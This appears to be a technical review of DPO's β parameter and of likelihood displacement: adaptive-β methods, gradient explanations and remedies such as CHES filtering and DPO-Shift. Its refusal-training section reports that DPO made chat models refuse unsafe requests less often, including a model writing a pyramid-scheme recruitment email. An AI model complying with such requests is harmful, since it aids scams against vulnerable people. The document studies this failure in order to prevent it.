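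The reason for raising β for pairs with a wide quality gap came from an experiment with Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data. When the two responses in a pair were similar in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42% to 33%. A higher β helped when Wu and colleagues made the responses easier to tell apart by replacing the rejected ones with output from a small fine-tuned model. They suspect that a model trained with a low β overfits such pairs.

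This evidence consists of win rates, which do not measure how far a model has drifted. The rule does not respond directly to drift either. M₀ follows the average margin, so β stays near β₀ when all the margins widen together, however far the model has moved.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents ε-DPO, a method that adjusts β for each preference pair. It estimates how the model would behave on that pair if it had been trained with a slightly smaller or larger β. Full retraining would take far too much compute, so the method approximates these two models by moving the current model's token scores slightly away from the reference model's scores for the smaller β, or towards them for the larger. DPO already computes both sets of scores, so the test adds no further passes through the models.

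If the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller value, β/(1 + ε). If the gap widens steadily as β rises, the pair gets the larger value, β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. With the selected ε of 0.01, one step changes β by at most about 1%, but the changes can accumulate.

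Lee and colleagues plot KL directly. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, forward KL and the AlpacaEval 2 score both rose faster during training when ε was larger. The paper also compares win rate against KL for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. The best ε-DPO model had a higher win rate than the best DPO model. TR-DPO, which periodically updates the reference model, drifted further than both and could not match ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL. These results concern how much quality a model gains for its drift, and ε-DPO does not limit the drift itself.

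In the same paper, Lee and colleagues challenge the rule in β-DPO. They found that their test tends to raise β on pairs with narrow gaps, where β-DPO would lower it. They defend this because a higher β scales up the gradient, which gives more weight to the pairs that confuse the model. This multiplier effect persists under AdamW, which they use, because it changes the weight of one pair relative to another. At ε = 0.01, however, the largest and smallest β values in a batch differ by only about 2%.

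DualLoop-DPO uses KL itself as the signal. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines two adjustments. One multiplies β by 1 + 4H, where H is the entropy of the batch, a measure of the model's uncertainty, so an entropy of 0.5 triples β. The other keeps a running average of the KL divergence and multiplies the base value of β at each step by

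exp(0.01 · (KL − 0.04) / 0.04)

where 0.04 is the target. If the KL stays at twice the target, β rises by 1% per step and more than triples over the 120 steps of a run. Chai does not specify whether the target is per token or per response, or whether the KL comes from stored or freshly sampled responses. Each choice could change its meaning considerably.

The controller raises β when drift is too high, which also conflicts with Chai's claim that a high β amplifies updates and causes excessive drift. The correction works if β mainly determines when updates fade. But the runs used about 300 pairs and batches of four, and the margins were probably still narrow after 120 steps. At that stage β acts mostly as a multiplier, so raising it would speed up drift under SGD and do little under Adam.

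Chai reports only win rates, not KL measurements, so the results don't show whether the controller kept the KL near its target. DualLoop-DPO beat the starting model in 87% of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts and a DPO run with fixed β in 86%, with two language models as judges and a single seed. It won about 91% of comparisons against β-DPO and ε-DPO according to GPT-4o-mini, and 64% according to Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Anthropic's safety prompts, the judges preferred the untrained starting model about 70% of the time.

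## A model trained to prefer No over Never

A β sweep measures how far a model moves from its reference, but not which responses gain the probability that others lose. The DPO loss falls whenever the rejected response loses proportionally more probability than the chosen one, even if the chosen response also becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it has occurred if both the preference loss and the average log probability of the chosen responses are lower after training than before.

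Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the stored responses lose goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite. The DPO loss is the same in both cases at every β, as it was for the three models with the same margin.

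### One prompt and one-token answers

Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training pairs or tokens, or supervised fine-tuning before DPO. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token answers.

The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Persona, a dataset whose prompts ask whether the model would make a given statement. The statements they used were about the idea that the ends justify the means. They first ran one pass of supervised fine-tuning to train the models to answer No, Never, Maybe or Perhaps to statements that endorse the idea, and Yes, Sure or a similar word to the others. They then picked one prompt at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on it at β = 0.1, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated each setting with ten prompts and kept only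 the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between an earlier and a later step, averaged over runs. OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B are openly available models with roughly 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Chosen, rejected | DPO | DPO without fine-tuning first | IPO |
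|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

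When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No over Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01. Five steps into training, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average, and its gain was among the three largest in each of the eight runs the team kept. But when the fine-tuned models learned to prefer Yes over No, most of the probability Yes lost went to variants such as a lower-case yes.

These drops happened during training and are not changes from start to finish. The probability of No in Gemma-2B fell from 0.65 to 0.44 at some point, but after 100 steps it was 0.84 above its starting value. Those runs as a whole therefore do not meet the definition of displacement. The probability of Sure in Llama 3 8B also finished well above where it began. Maybe, No and Never were each among the top gainers in only one of the five runs the team kept.

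The shift toward Yes in OLMo-1B was temporary too. By step 25, the token for lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and by step 100 that token and its capitalized version held most of the probability, so the final output was still no, in a different spelling. The early steps still matter because an ordinary DPO run passes over each pair only a few times and might stop around step 5.

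Displacement also occurred in models without supervised fine-tuning, though the drops were much smaller for OLMo-1B. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to almost zero while that of "certain" rose by 0.93, but "Sure" had recovered completely by step 100. When the base version of Gemma-2B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 within five steps in seven of ten runs.

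For IPO, the team set β to 0.01 and used a learning rate ten times lower, because higher rates made training unstable. OLMo-1B's probability of No again fell to 0.01, and its probability of Yes had risen by 0.50 by step 25. The drops in the other five settings were much smaller, but this may be due to the lower learning rate rather than the IPO loss.

Displacement therefore does not require any of the causes proposed earlier. A network with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity to learn one label on one prompt, and with a single pair, no other pairs can interfere. Many pairs or long responses could still make displacement worse.

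### Why the opposite answer can gain

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Each token in its vocabulary also has a list of numbers, its unembedding vector. The token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the two, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

DPO widens the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens' logits. The quickest way to do this through the hidden state is to move it along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This changes every token's logit in proportion to the inner product of its vector with that difference. Razin and colleagues proved that the log probabilities of the other tokens grow at these same relative rates, apart from a term common to all of them.

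An invented example with two-number vectors shows the consequence. Let No be (2, 1), Never be (3, 0) and Yes be (−2, 1). The difference between No and Never is (−1, 1), and its inner products with the three vectors are

- No: −2 + 1 = −1
- Never: −3 + 0 = −3
- Yes: 2 + 1 = 3

Never loses three times as much as No, so the margin between them widens as intended, but Yes gains. One can think of the first number as the amount of negation in a word. Never has more of it than No, so favouring No over Never reduces negation, which favours Yes. No loses because its inner product with Never, 6, is larger than its inner product with itself, 5.

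Suppose the hidden state starts at (0.5, 1.5) and moves along the difference. The probabilities are then:

| Margin in nats | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

At a margin of 2, the model nearly always answers Yes, and the DPO loss at β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598.

The example leaves out that training also changes the token vectors. Razin and colleagues proved that if the hidden state were fixed and only the vectors could change, the chosen token would never lose probability, so displacement in their model comes from movement of the hidden state. Because the vectors change, the tokens that gain probability first do not necessarily keep gaining. This may be why OLMo-1B moved from Yes back to a variant of no, although the team did not trace the cause.

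In the real models, the part of the difference vector perpendicular to the chosen token's vector was longer than the part along it in all six settings. For No and Never, the perpendicular and parallel lengths were 2.26 and 1.62 in OLMo-1B, and 3.14 and 0.16 in Gemma-2B. A large perpendicular part allows unrelated tokens to gain probability, but it does not predict when the opposite answer will gain. OLMo-1B's lengths for Yes and No were similar to those for No and Never, at 2.01 and 1.53, yet its probability stayed on variants of Yes.

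### From tokens to whole responses

A longer response has one hidden state for each token that the model has to predict. Razin and colleagues extended their analysis to such responses and derived a measure of how much a pair should contribute to displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w is the sum of the hidden states along the chosen response and H_l the sum along the rejected one, then

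CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and ‖H_w‖² is the inner product of H_w with itself. A higher score means more similar responses and predicts a larger fall in the chosen one. If the two sums were (2, 1) and (3, 0), the score would be 6 − 5 = 1. With (−2, 1) as the rejected sum, it would be −3 − 5 = −8.

The score simplifies the theory, in which every pair of positions has its own weight between −2 and 2. Across the models and datasets tested, more than 69% of these weights were positive on average, so the score sets them all to one.

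To test the score, they computed it for pairs from two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They selected 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran one pass of DPO on each group at β = 0.1. The higher a group's scores, the more log probability its chosen responses lost, and in the UltraFeedback runs the two rankings matched perfectly for every model. Chosen responses in the groups with the lowest scores gained probability. Since β, the number of pairs and the number of steps were the same for every group, the choice of pairs alone determined whether the chosen responses became more or less likely.

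Two simpler measures, edit distance and the inner product of the two final hidden states, failed this test. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and earlier work had linked it to displacement. When the team grouped pairs by either measure, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group.

Response length makes the score harder to interpret. Hidden states in current models tend to point in similar directions, and for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback more than 99% of the inner products between them were positive. A long rejected response therefore adds many positive terms, and the highest-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. High scores may partly reflect that training pushes down more tokens in such pairs. The refusal training experiments, in which displacement made models less likely to refuse, used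 a version of the score that corrects for length. The ranking test was also short, with only 16 steps per run (512 pairs at a batch size of 32).

### Falling likelihood as a sign of movement

Rafailov and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that it is normal for the chosen responses' probability to fall, and they credit the argument to earlier work. If the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model, their average log ratio is about minus the forward KL, so it has to fall as the model moves away from the reference.

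In a sweep on Reddit summaries, the win rate first rose and then declined as likelihoods fell further. The researchers conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement.

Where the assumption holds, a fall in the average is "necessary" for improvement almost by definition. The average falls whenever the model differs from its reference, and a model cannot improve without changing. The sweep also shows that a large enough fall is associated with worse summaries, but it does not show which responses gained the lost probability.

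The approximation is also weaker when a reference model writes both responses in each pair and a judge then picks one. The chosen response is the better of two samples, and so not a typical one. Let u_w and u_l be the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Taken together, the two responses are still two ordinary samples, so the average of u_w + u_l is minus twice the forward KL. The average of u_w − u_l is the average margin. Adding the two and dividing by two gives

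average of u_w = ½ · (average margin) − forward KL

On held-out pairs of this kind, the chosen responses lose probability on average only if the forward KL exceeds half the average margin. With an average margin of 4 nats, the threshold is a forward KL of 2 nats. Near the reference model, the margin grows in proportion to the change in the model and the KL grows with the square of that change, so the chosen responses should gain probability at first. If they lose probability from the earliest steps, the forward KL alone cannot be the reason.

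The forward-KL argument does not cover the single-token experiments either. Those experiments use one fixed answer rather than a sample of answers, and a model can always make one answer more probable by making the others less probable. Displacement also occurred in models that had never been fine-tuned on the chosen tokens.

However, those experiments give little evidence about long answers, where a particular summary can lose probability while other wordings of it gain probability. Razin and colleagues consider displacement often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has worked well there. When a task has few correct answers, the lost probability is less likely to go to another correct one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to degrade performance on mathematics and reasoning, and links the harm to the small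 number of correct responses.

### Competing explanations

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain displacement through the gradients of the two log probabilities. Let g_w be the gradient for the chosen response and g_l the gradient for the rejected one. After one small step of gradient descent on a single pair, the log probabilities change by approximately

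- chosen: C · (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)
- rejected: C · (⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is the learning rate times β · σ(−βΔ). The two changes depend on each other through the inner product, which they call gradient entanglement. If the inner product is larger than ‖g_w‖², the chosen response falls. The margin still widens, because the rejected response falls further.

If the invented vectors for No and Never are read as gradients, this formula gives changes of C · (5 − 6) = −C for No and C · (6 − 9) = −3C for Never, so both fall. Reversing the preference gives changes of 3C for Never and C for No, so both rise. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues also worry about a joint rise, because it could make a model more likely to give an unsafe response that training was supposed to discourage. They observed both patterns on Reddit summaries, but note that a joint fall is more common because the rejected gradient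 is often larger.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the inner products on UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, which is necessary but not sufficient for the chosen response's probability to fall. It was smaller than ‖g_l‖² for 81.7% of pairs. For the rest, a step on any one of them alone would raise the rejected response's probability. After DPO, the average log probability of both responses was also lower on the test set, so displacement occurred even on pairs the model had not trained on.

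They attribute the positive inner products to how similar the responses are, and give an example in which the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female." Displacement comes from pairs that are similar but not identical, because identical responses have identical gradients, which cancel.

Two other accounts focus on what happens to the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect", in which probability removed from a rejected response tends to go to answers the model already favoured instead of to the chosen one. Yan and colleagues describe three "3D-properties": the rejected response's probability drops drastically, learning degrades into mere suppression, and there is a dispersion effect on responses absent from the data.

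Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) bring most of these accounts into one framework in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*. They show that many preference losses push the model along the same two directions, g_w and −g_l, and differ only in how they weight each one. DPO gives both the weight β · σ(−βΔ). They argue that this equal weighting explains the squeezing effect, because the update from the rejected response can outweigh the update from the chosen one.

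In Yang and colleagues' analysis, the probability of the chosen response rises and that of the rejected one falls only if the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected one's lies within a certain band. For the invented vectors, the band runs from 6/5 = 1.2 to 9/6 = 1.5. DPO's ratio is 1, which is too low. DPO-Shift raises the ratio by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a number below 1. A multiplier of 0.75 gives a ratio of 1.33, which is inside the band. But Yang and colleagues also show that DPO-Shift reaches a narrower margin than DPO would.

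Chen, Wu and colleagues instead rescale the two gradients during training to keep the ratio near the middle of the band. On Mistral 7B, this raised DPO's average score over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. This comparison makes rescaling look better than it is, though. Without rescaling, DPO scored exactly the same on three benchmarks as another method that had failed badly, which suggests that both models had collapsed into the same uninformative answers. On Qwen2.5 7B, where plain DPO worked, rescaling raised the average only from 44.8 to 45.3.

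Interference between pairs is another possible cause. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), updates on isolated pairs behaved as expected and also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one. With many pairs, updates from one pair affected related responses in others, which could lower the probability of chosen responses. Razin and colleagues also proved that adding pairs can make a chosen response less likely even when the preferences in those pairs are unrelated to it.

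These accounts mostly complement each other. Gradient entanglement gives the condition under which a step lowers the chosen response's probability, the token vectors and hidden states explain why the inner product is large, and spillover adds the influence of other pairs. The evidence is strongest that the data matter and that edit distance is a poor guide. The evidence is weaker on which pairs matter most in large mixed datasets. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still says only that similar pairs "might contribute more than others", and notes that the studies attributing the problem to similarity measured it in different ways. It also remains unclear where the lost probability goes in long responses.

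### What β changes

For a single pair, β appears in the gradient only through the factor β · σ(−βΔ), which scales both responses' gradients equally. It therefore cancels from the ratio that determines whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. At a given point in training, no positive β can turn a step that lowers the chosen response's probability into one that raises it.

β does affect how far the model continues in that direction. In the invented example, the model reaches a probability of 0.88 for Yes at a margin of 2 nats. At β = 0.1, the weight σ(−βΔ) is still 0.45 at that point, compared with 0.5 at the start. Only a β dozens of times larger would make updates fade before Yes takes over. At β = 5, the weight is 0.007 by a margin of 1. Such a β would also stop the model from learning much else.

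IPO makes the trade-off explicit because its target margin is 1/(2β). In the example, training to this target gives Yes a probability of 0.88 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.5, Yes and No are tied at 0.47, and at β = 1, No is at 0.63 and Yes at 0.23. In their single-token experiments, Razin and colleagues found that IPO with β above 0.01 hardly changed the log probabilities. They ran all their DPO experiments at β = 0.1, so their results don't show how displacement under DPO depends on β.

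Over a whole batch, β also indirectly affects direction, because pairs have different margins. As in the Reddit sweep, training with a small β keeps pushing on pairs the model already separates, and if those pairs tend to cause displacement, they keep causing it.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason not to rely on β. It proves that the DPO loss follows from the usual penalized objective, but also from one whose KL penalty covers only the stored responses. In a full KL divergence, the term π · log(π/π_ref) for any one response is lowest when π is π_ref/e, about 37% of the reference probability. The terms cannot all reach this minimum at once, because the probabilities must add up to one. When the sum includes only the two stored responses, both terms can reach it, because the rest of the probability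 can go to other responses without penalty.

If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as the stored ones, the best model for this second objective gives each stored response at most 37% of its reference probability. The exact fraction is exp(−1 − (r* − r)/β), where r is the stored response's reward and r* is the best reward outside the data. For a reward gap of 0.1, that is 14% at β = 0.1, 33% at β = 1 and 36% at β = 5. Raising β moves the fraction toward 37% but never above it. This does not prove that training reaches such a model, but both objectives give the same loss.

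The same team proposes SquaredPO, which replaces the KL penalty with one that is lowest at the reference probability. The resulting loss gives each response its own coefficient, β divided by π/π_ref. If a chosen response falls to a tenth of its reference probability and the rejected one to a hundredth, their coefficients become 10β and 100β. At β = 0.1, the quantity inside the sigmoid is about 44, compared with 0.23 under DPO, so updates on that pair have practically stopped. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SquaredPO on Reddit summaries for four passes and report competitive performance and less displacement than with DPO.

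## Refusal training that lowered the refusal rate

Displacement can do a lot of damage when a request is harmful, because refusal is almost the only acceptable answer. In the second half of their paper, Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests. Both models refused less often after training.

### Preference pairs from the models' own answers

The two models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chat models from Google and Meta that already refused most unsafe requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 requests that a model should decline. Razin and colleagues dropped 15 requests that lacked human-labeled example answers and set aside 15% of the rest for testing, which left about 370 for training.

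For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model they were about to train, so both came from the reference model, as the derivation of DPO assumes. A judge model built for SORRY-Bench labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal. When both answers had the same label, a small reward model called PairRM picked the winner, though picking at random gave similar results.

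Training made one pass through the pairs at β = 0.1, which is about 12 steps of 32 pairs. The team tried five learning rates and kept the largest one that still lowered the loss by the end of training. For both models this was 0.000005, fifty times the rate in their test of the CHES score on public datasets. A lower rate would probably have changed the models less.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change in chosen response's log probability |
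|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

These figures are for the training prompts. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The changes in log probability are averages over three runs, which varied little for Gemma (standard deviation 5.3) and a lot for Llama (22.1).

The last column greatly overstates the loss of refusals. A fall of 48 nats means that the particular refusal in the data became practically impossible, but a model can refuse in many other wordings. Llama's overall probability of refusing fell from 0.744 to 0.334, a drop of only 0.8 nats. Gemma's chosen responses lost more probability than Llama's, yet Gemma kept more of its refusals.

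### Why two refusals make a dangerous pair

The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. In those pairs, the label recorded only which refusal PairRM ranked higher.

Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer must have been rare. If the sampled answers had the refusal rates in the table, fewer than 9% of Llama's pairs and fewer than 21% of Gemma's could have been of this kind. This bound is rough because the team sampled the training answers with more randomness than the answers it used to measure refusals.

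In one published example, Llama was asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and after training it wrote the email. Its chosen answer began "I cannot write an email" and its rejected answer began "I can't help you". The two differ from the second word on, so training first favoured "cannot" over "can't", which is the same kind of lesson as preferring No to Never.

When Razin and colleagues trained on only the pairs with two refusals, or only those with two non-refusals, the chosen responses lost probability and refusal rates fell about as much as with the full dataset. The drop after training on non-refusals doesn't fit the simple idea that probability moves to the opposite of the training answers, since that would have produced more refusals. The team traced where the probability went for single tokens but not for individual responses, so the evidence that it went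 to harmful answers is the refusal rate and the examples.

### Removing similar pairs

Razin and colleagues' first remedy was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. This score averages the hidden states along each response instead of adding them up. Pairs with two answers of the same type tended to score higher than mixed pairs.

They compared this with two alternatives. One added a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss to reward high probability on the chosen response. The other replaced the data with "gold" pairs, each pairing a refusal with a non-refusal, which were written by various other models and labeled by people. The table gives the change in the chosen response's log probability, in nats, for DPO at β = 0.1 and IPO at β = 0.01.

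| Training | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| With fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 |
| Lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |

All three remedies prevented the drop in refusals under DPO. Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the fine-tuning term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability in the filtered runs. That probability presumably went to other refusals, so the displacement was harmless. A developer who judged the remedies by the probability of the chosen responses would have preferred the fine-tuning term.

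The filter's main drawback is that it discards most of the data. Keeping 5% of the 370 pairs leaves about 18, less than one batch, so a single pass would take one training step instead of twelve. Part of the benefit could come from training less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. The experiment measured only refusals, so it doesn't show whether models trained on the filtered data remained as helpful on ordinary requests. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering helps with general instruction following.

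For refusal training, a developer who already has a judge's labels might get much of the same benefit from a simpler rule that discards every pair whose two answers are of the same type. The gold data follow this rule by construction, although their responses came from other models and training on them used a learning rate five times lower.

### What the fine-tuning term trades away

The fine-tuning term adds −c · log π(y_w|x) to the loss, where c is a positive coefficient. It always pushes up the probability of the chosen response, but it can also raise the probability of the rejected response if the two are similar.

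The invented vectors for No, (2, 1), and Never, (3, 0), show the trade-off if we read them as gradients. At β = 0.1, the first DPO step has a weight of 0.05. Per unit of learning rate, the log probabilities change by

- No (chosen): 0.05 · (5 − 6) + 5c = −0.05 + 5c
- Never (rejected): 0.05 · (6 − 9) + 6c = −0.15 + 6c

The chosen response's probability stops falling at c = 0.01, and the rejected response's stops falling at c = 0.025. At c = 0.1 the margin no longer widens, so training no longer teaches the model which answer is better. All three thresholds are proportional to the DPO weight, β · σ(−βΔ), so they would be five times as high at β = 0.5. β can therefore affect whether the chosen response's probability rises or falls once the loss includes a separate fine-tuning term. That term dominates as the margin grows and the DPO weight shrinks.

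Razin and colleagues tried c = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and for each model kept the value that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. Even with this tuning, the term did worse than filtering.

Keeping the chosen responses close to the reference model also does not keep the model's other outputs close to it. Yuan (2026, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, with a fine-tuning term of 0.5 and β = 0.5. The loss used log probabilities per token, and LoRA changed only 8 of the model's 32 layers. The chosen responses stayed within 0.08 nats per token of the reference model, while the rejected ones fell by about 14 nats per token. Over 96% of the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected responses.

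Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 items each, using eight seeds. Accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points at extracting fields from a filing, by 3.5 points at writing tool calls, and by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories by answering with a bare label. The preference data contained nothing resembling the sorting task. Yuan did no run without the fine-tuning term, so it is unclear whether the term made the damage smaller or larger. Yuan also measured the margin on the uncompressed 16-bit model and found it less than half as large as on the 4-bit version used in training.

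### DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift

Two other remedies change the weight of each response inside the DPO loss. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024). Their method subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. If u_w is the chosen response's log ratio and k a positive coefficient, the loss on a pair is

−log σ(β · (Δ − k · max(0, −u_w)))

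While the chosen response is below its reference level, its gradient has 1 + k times the weight of the rejected response's gradient. For the invented vectors, a ratio between 1.2 and 1.5 raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, so k has to lie between 0.2 and 0.5. A larger k would raise both until the chosen response returns to its reference level. Changing β does not change the ratio, because β multiplies both the penalty and the margin. It would change the ratio if the penalty were replaced by a separate fine-tuning term.

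The penalty only discourages the model from lowering the probability of the chosen response. Of the three models with the same margin in the earlier example, it would penalize model B, whose chosen response had fallen from 10% to 0.09%. It would not penalize model C, although C had stopped giving any response outside the dataset and had by far the largest reverse KL. Razin and colleagues discuss DPO-Positive as a variant but did not run it on the refusal data.

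DPO-Shift shrinks the rejected response's implicit reward by multiplying it by a factor f. Yang and colleagues tested fixed values from 0.5 to 0.95, and schedules that moved f during training, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Lower values of f kept the chosen responses more probable but reduced the share of test pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. With f at 1.05, the model quickly began producing unreadable text.

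At f = 0.95, DPO-Shift had almost the same ranking accuracy as DPO, but its perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so DPO's loss on those responses was about 1.4 nats per token higher.

The gains in quality were smaller. The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

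| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Of the 16 settings, 7 beat DPO on Llama and 3 on Qwen, and the best setting differed between the models. Choosing the best of 16 scores would produce some apparent gain even if the method did nothing. Yang and colleagues did not test refusals, but they also report that DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO in direct comparisons when f was close to 1. Their judge was given the dataset's reference answer and took closeness to it into account, which favours a method designed to keep the chosen response probable.

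The tests of these remedies tracked the chosen response's probability and some measure of behaviour, but not KL divergence, so the remedies cannot be ranked by how far they let a model drift as a whole.

### Safety training on newer models

Later work on safety training found different failures. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, took base models from eight families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. They fine-tuned the models on general instructions, then trained them with DPO and other methods on PKU-Safe-RLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences.

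DPO made these models much harder to lead into harmful answers on a group of benchmarks that included SORRY-Bench. On Gemma 2, the model for which the paper reports the probability of the chosen responses, that probability fell, so displacement occurred alongside better safety. However, the DPO models refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers in general. IPO kept quality high but added little safety.

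The data probably explains part of the contrast with the earlier result. A base model that has only learned to follow instructions has no strong tendency to refuse, and its training pairs came from a fixed dataset. The two chat models had generated their own pairs, and most of those contained two refusals.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a third outcome, in which three attempts to teach refusal with DPO did not change the model's compliance with harmful requests. In one attempt, which used pairs the model had generated itself, the margin grew and the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. With so few requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 17%.

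Outside safety, displacement has accompanied worse answers in some runs but not in others. Pipano and colleagues report that DPO's win rate against the starting model on Reddit summaries fell well below 50% by the second pass through the data. The win rate did not fall that far with SquaredPO, which caused milder displacement. A smaller fall in the chosen response's probability does not necessarily ruin the summaries, and in the filtered refusal runs, refusals rose even when that probability fell by a large amount.

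### β and the unsafe prompts

Razin and colleagues did not vary β in the refusal experiment. They used the common value of 0.1 for every DPO run and 0.01 for every IPO run, which puts IPO's target margin at 50 nats. IPO's finite target did not prevent displacement here, but a target that wide provides little restraint. It is unknown whether a larger β would have preserved the refusals.

Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β in safety training on Llama 3.1. At β = 0.01, the quality of the DPO model's answers collapsed, which made its safety score meaningless. They conclude from how benchmark scores changed with β that β in DPO does not predictably limit drift from the reference model, but they do not report KL divergence.

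The Suan method drops the reference model from the preference loss and adds a separate penalty for each stored response, β · log cosh(u/2), where u is the response's log ratio. The penalty grows when a stored response's probability moves in either direction, but it doesn't cover other responses. Without the factor β, it is 0.34 for model A, 4.43 for model B and 0.51 for model C in the earlier example, so it detects the joint fall in probability that the DPO loss misses. Raising β steadily brought Suan's scores closer to the reference model's. Suan's settings were tuned, while its rivals used the settings from their original papers, so the comparison of quality favours Suan.

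Nobody measured the KL, but the refusal data allow a rough estimate. Both answers in each pair were samples from the reference model, so the forward KL is about the average fall in the chosen response's log probability plus half the average margin. The loss fell, so the average margin was positive, and the forward KL on the unsafe training prompts was at least about 48 nats per response for Llama and 59 for Gemma. The log probabilities of fresh answers to the same prompts may have changed less than those of the training answers, but β = 0.1 clearly did not keep either model near its reference on these prompts.

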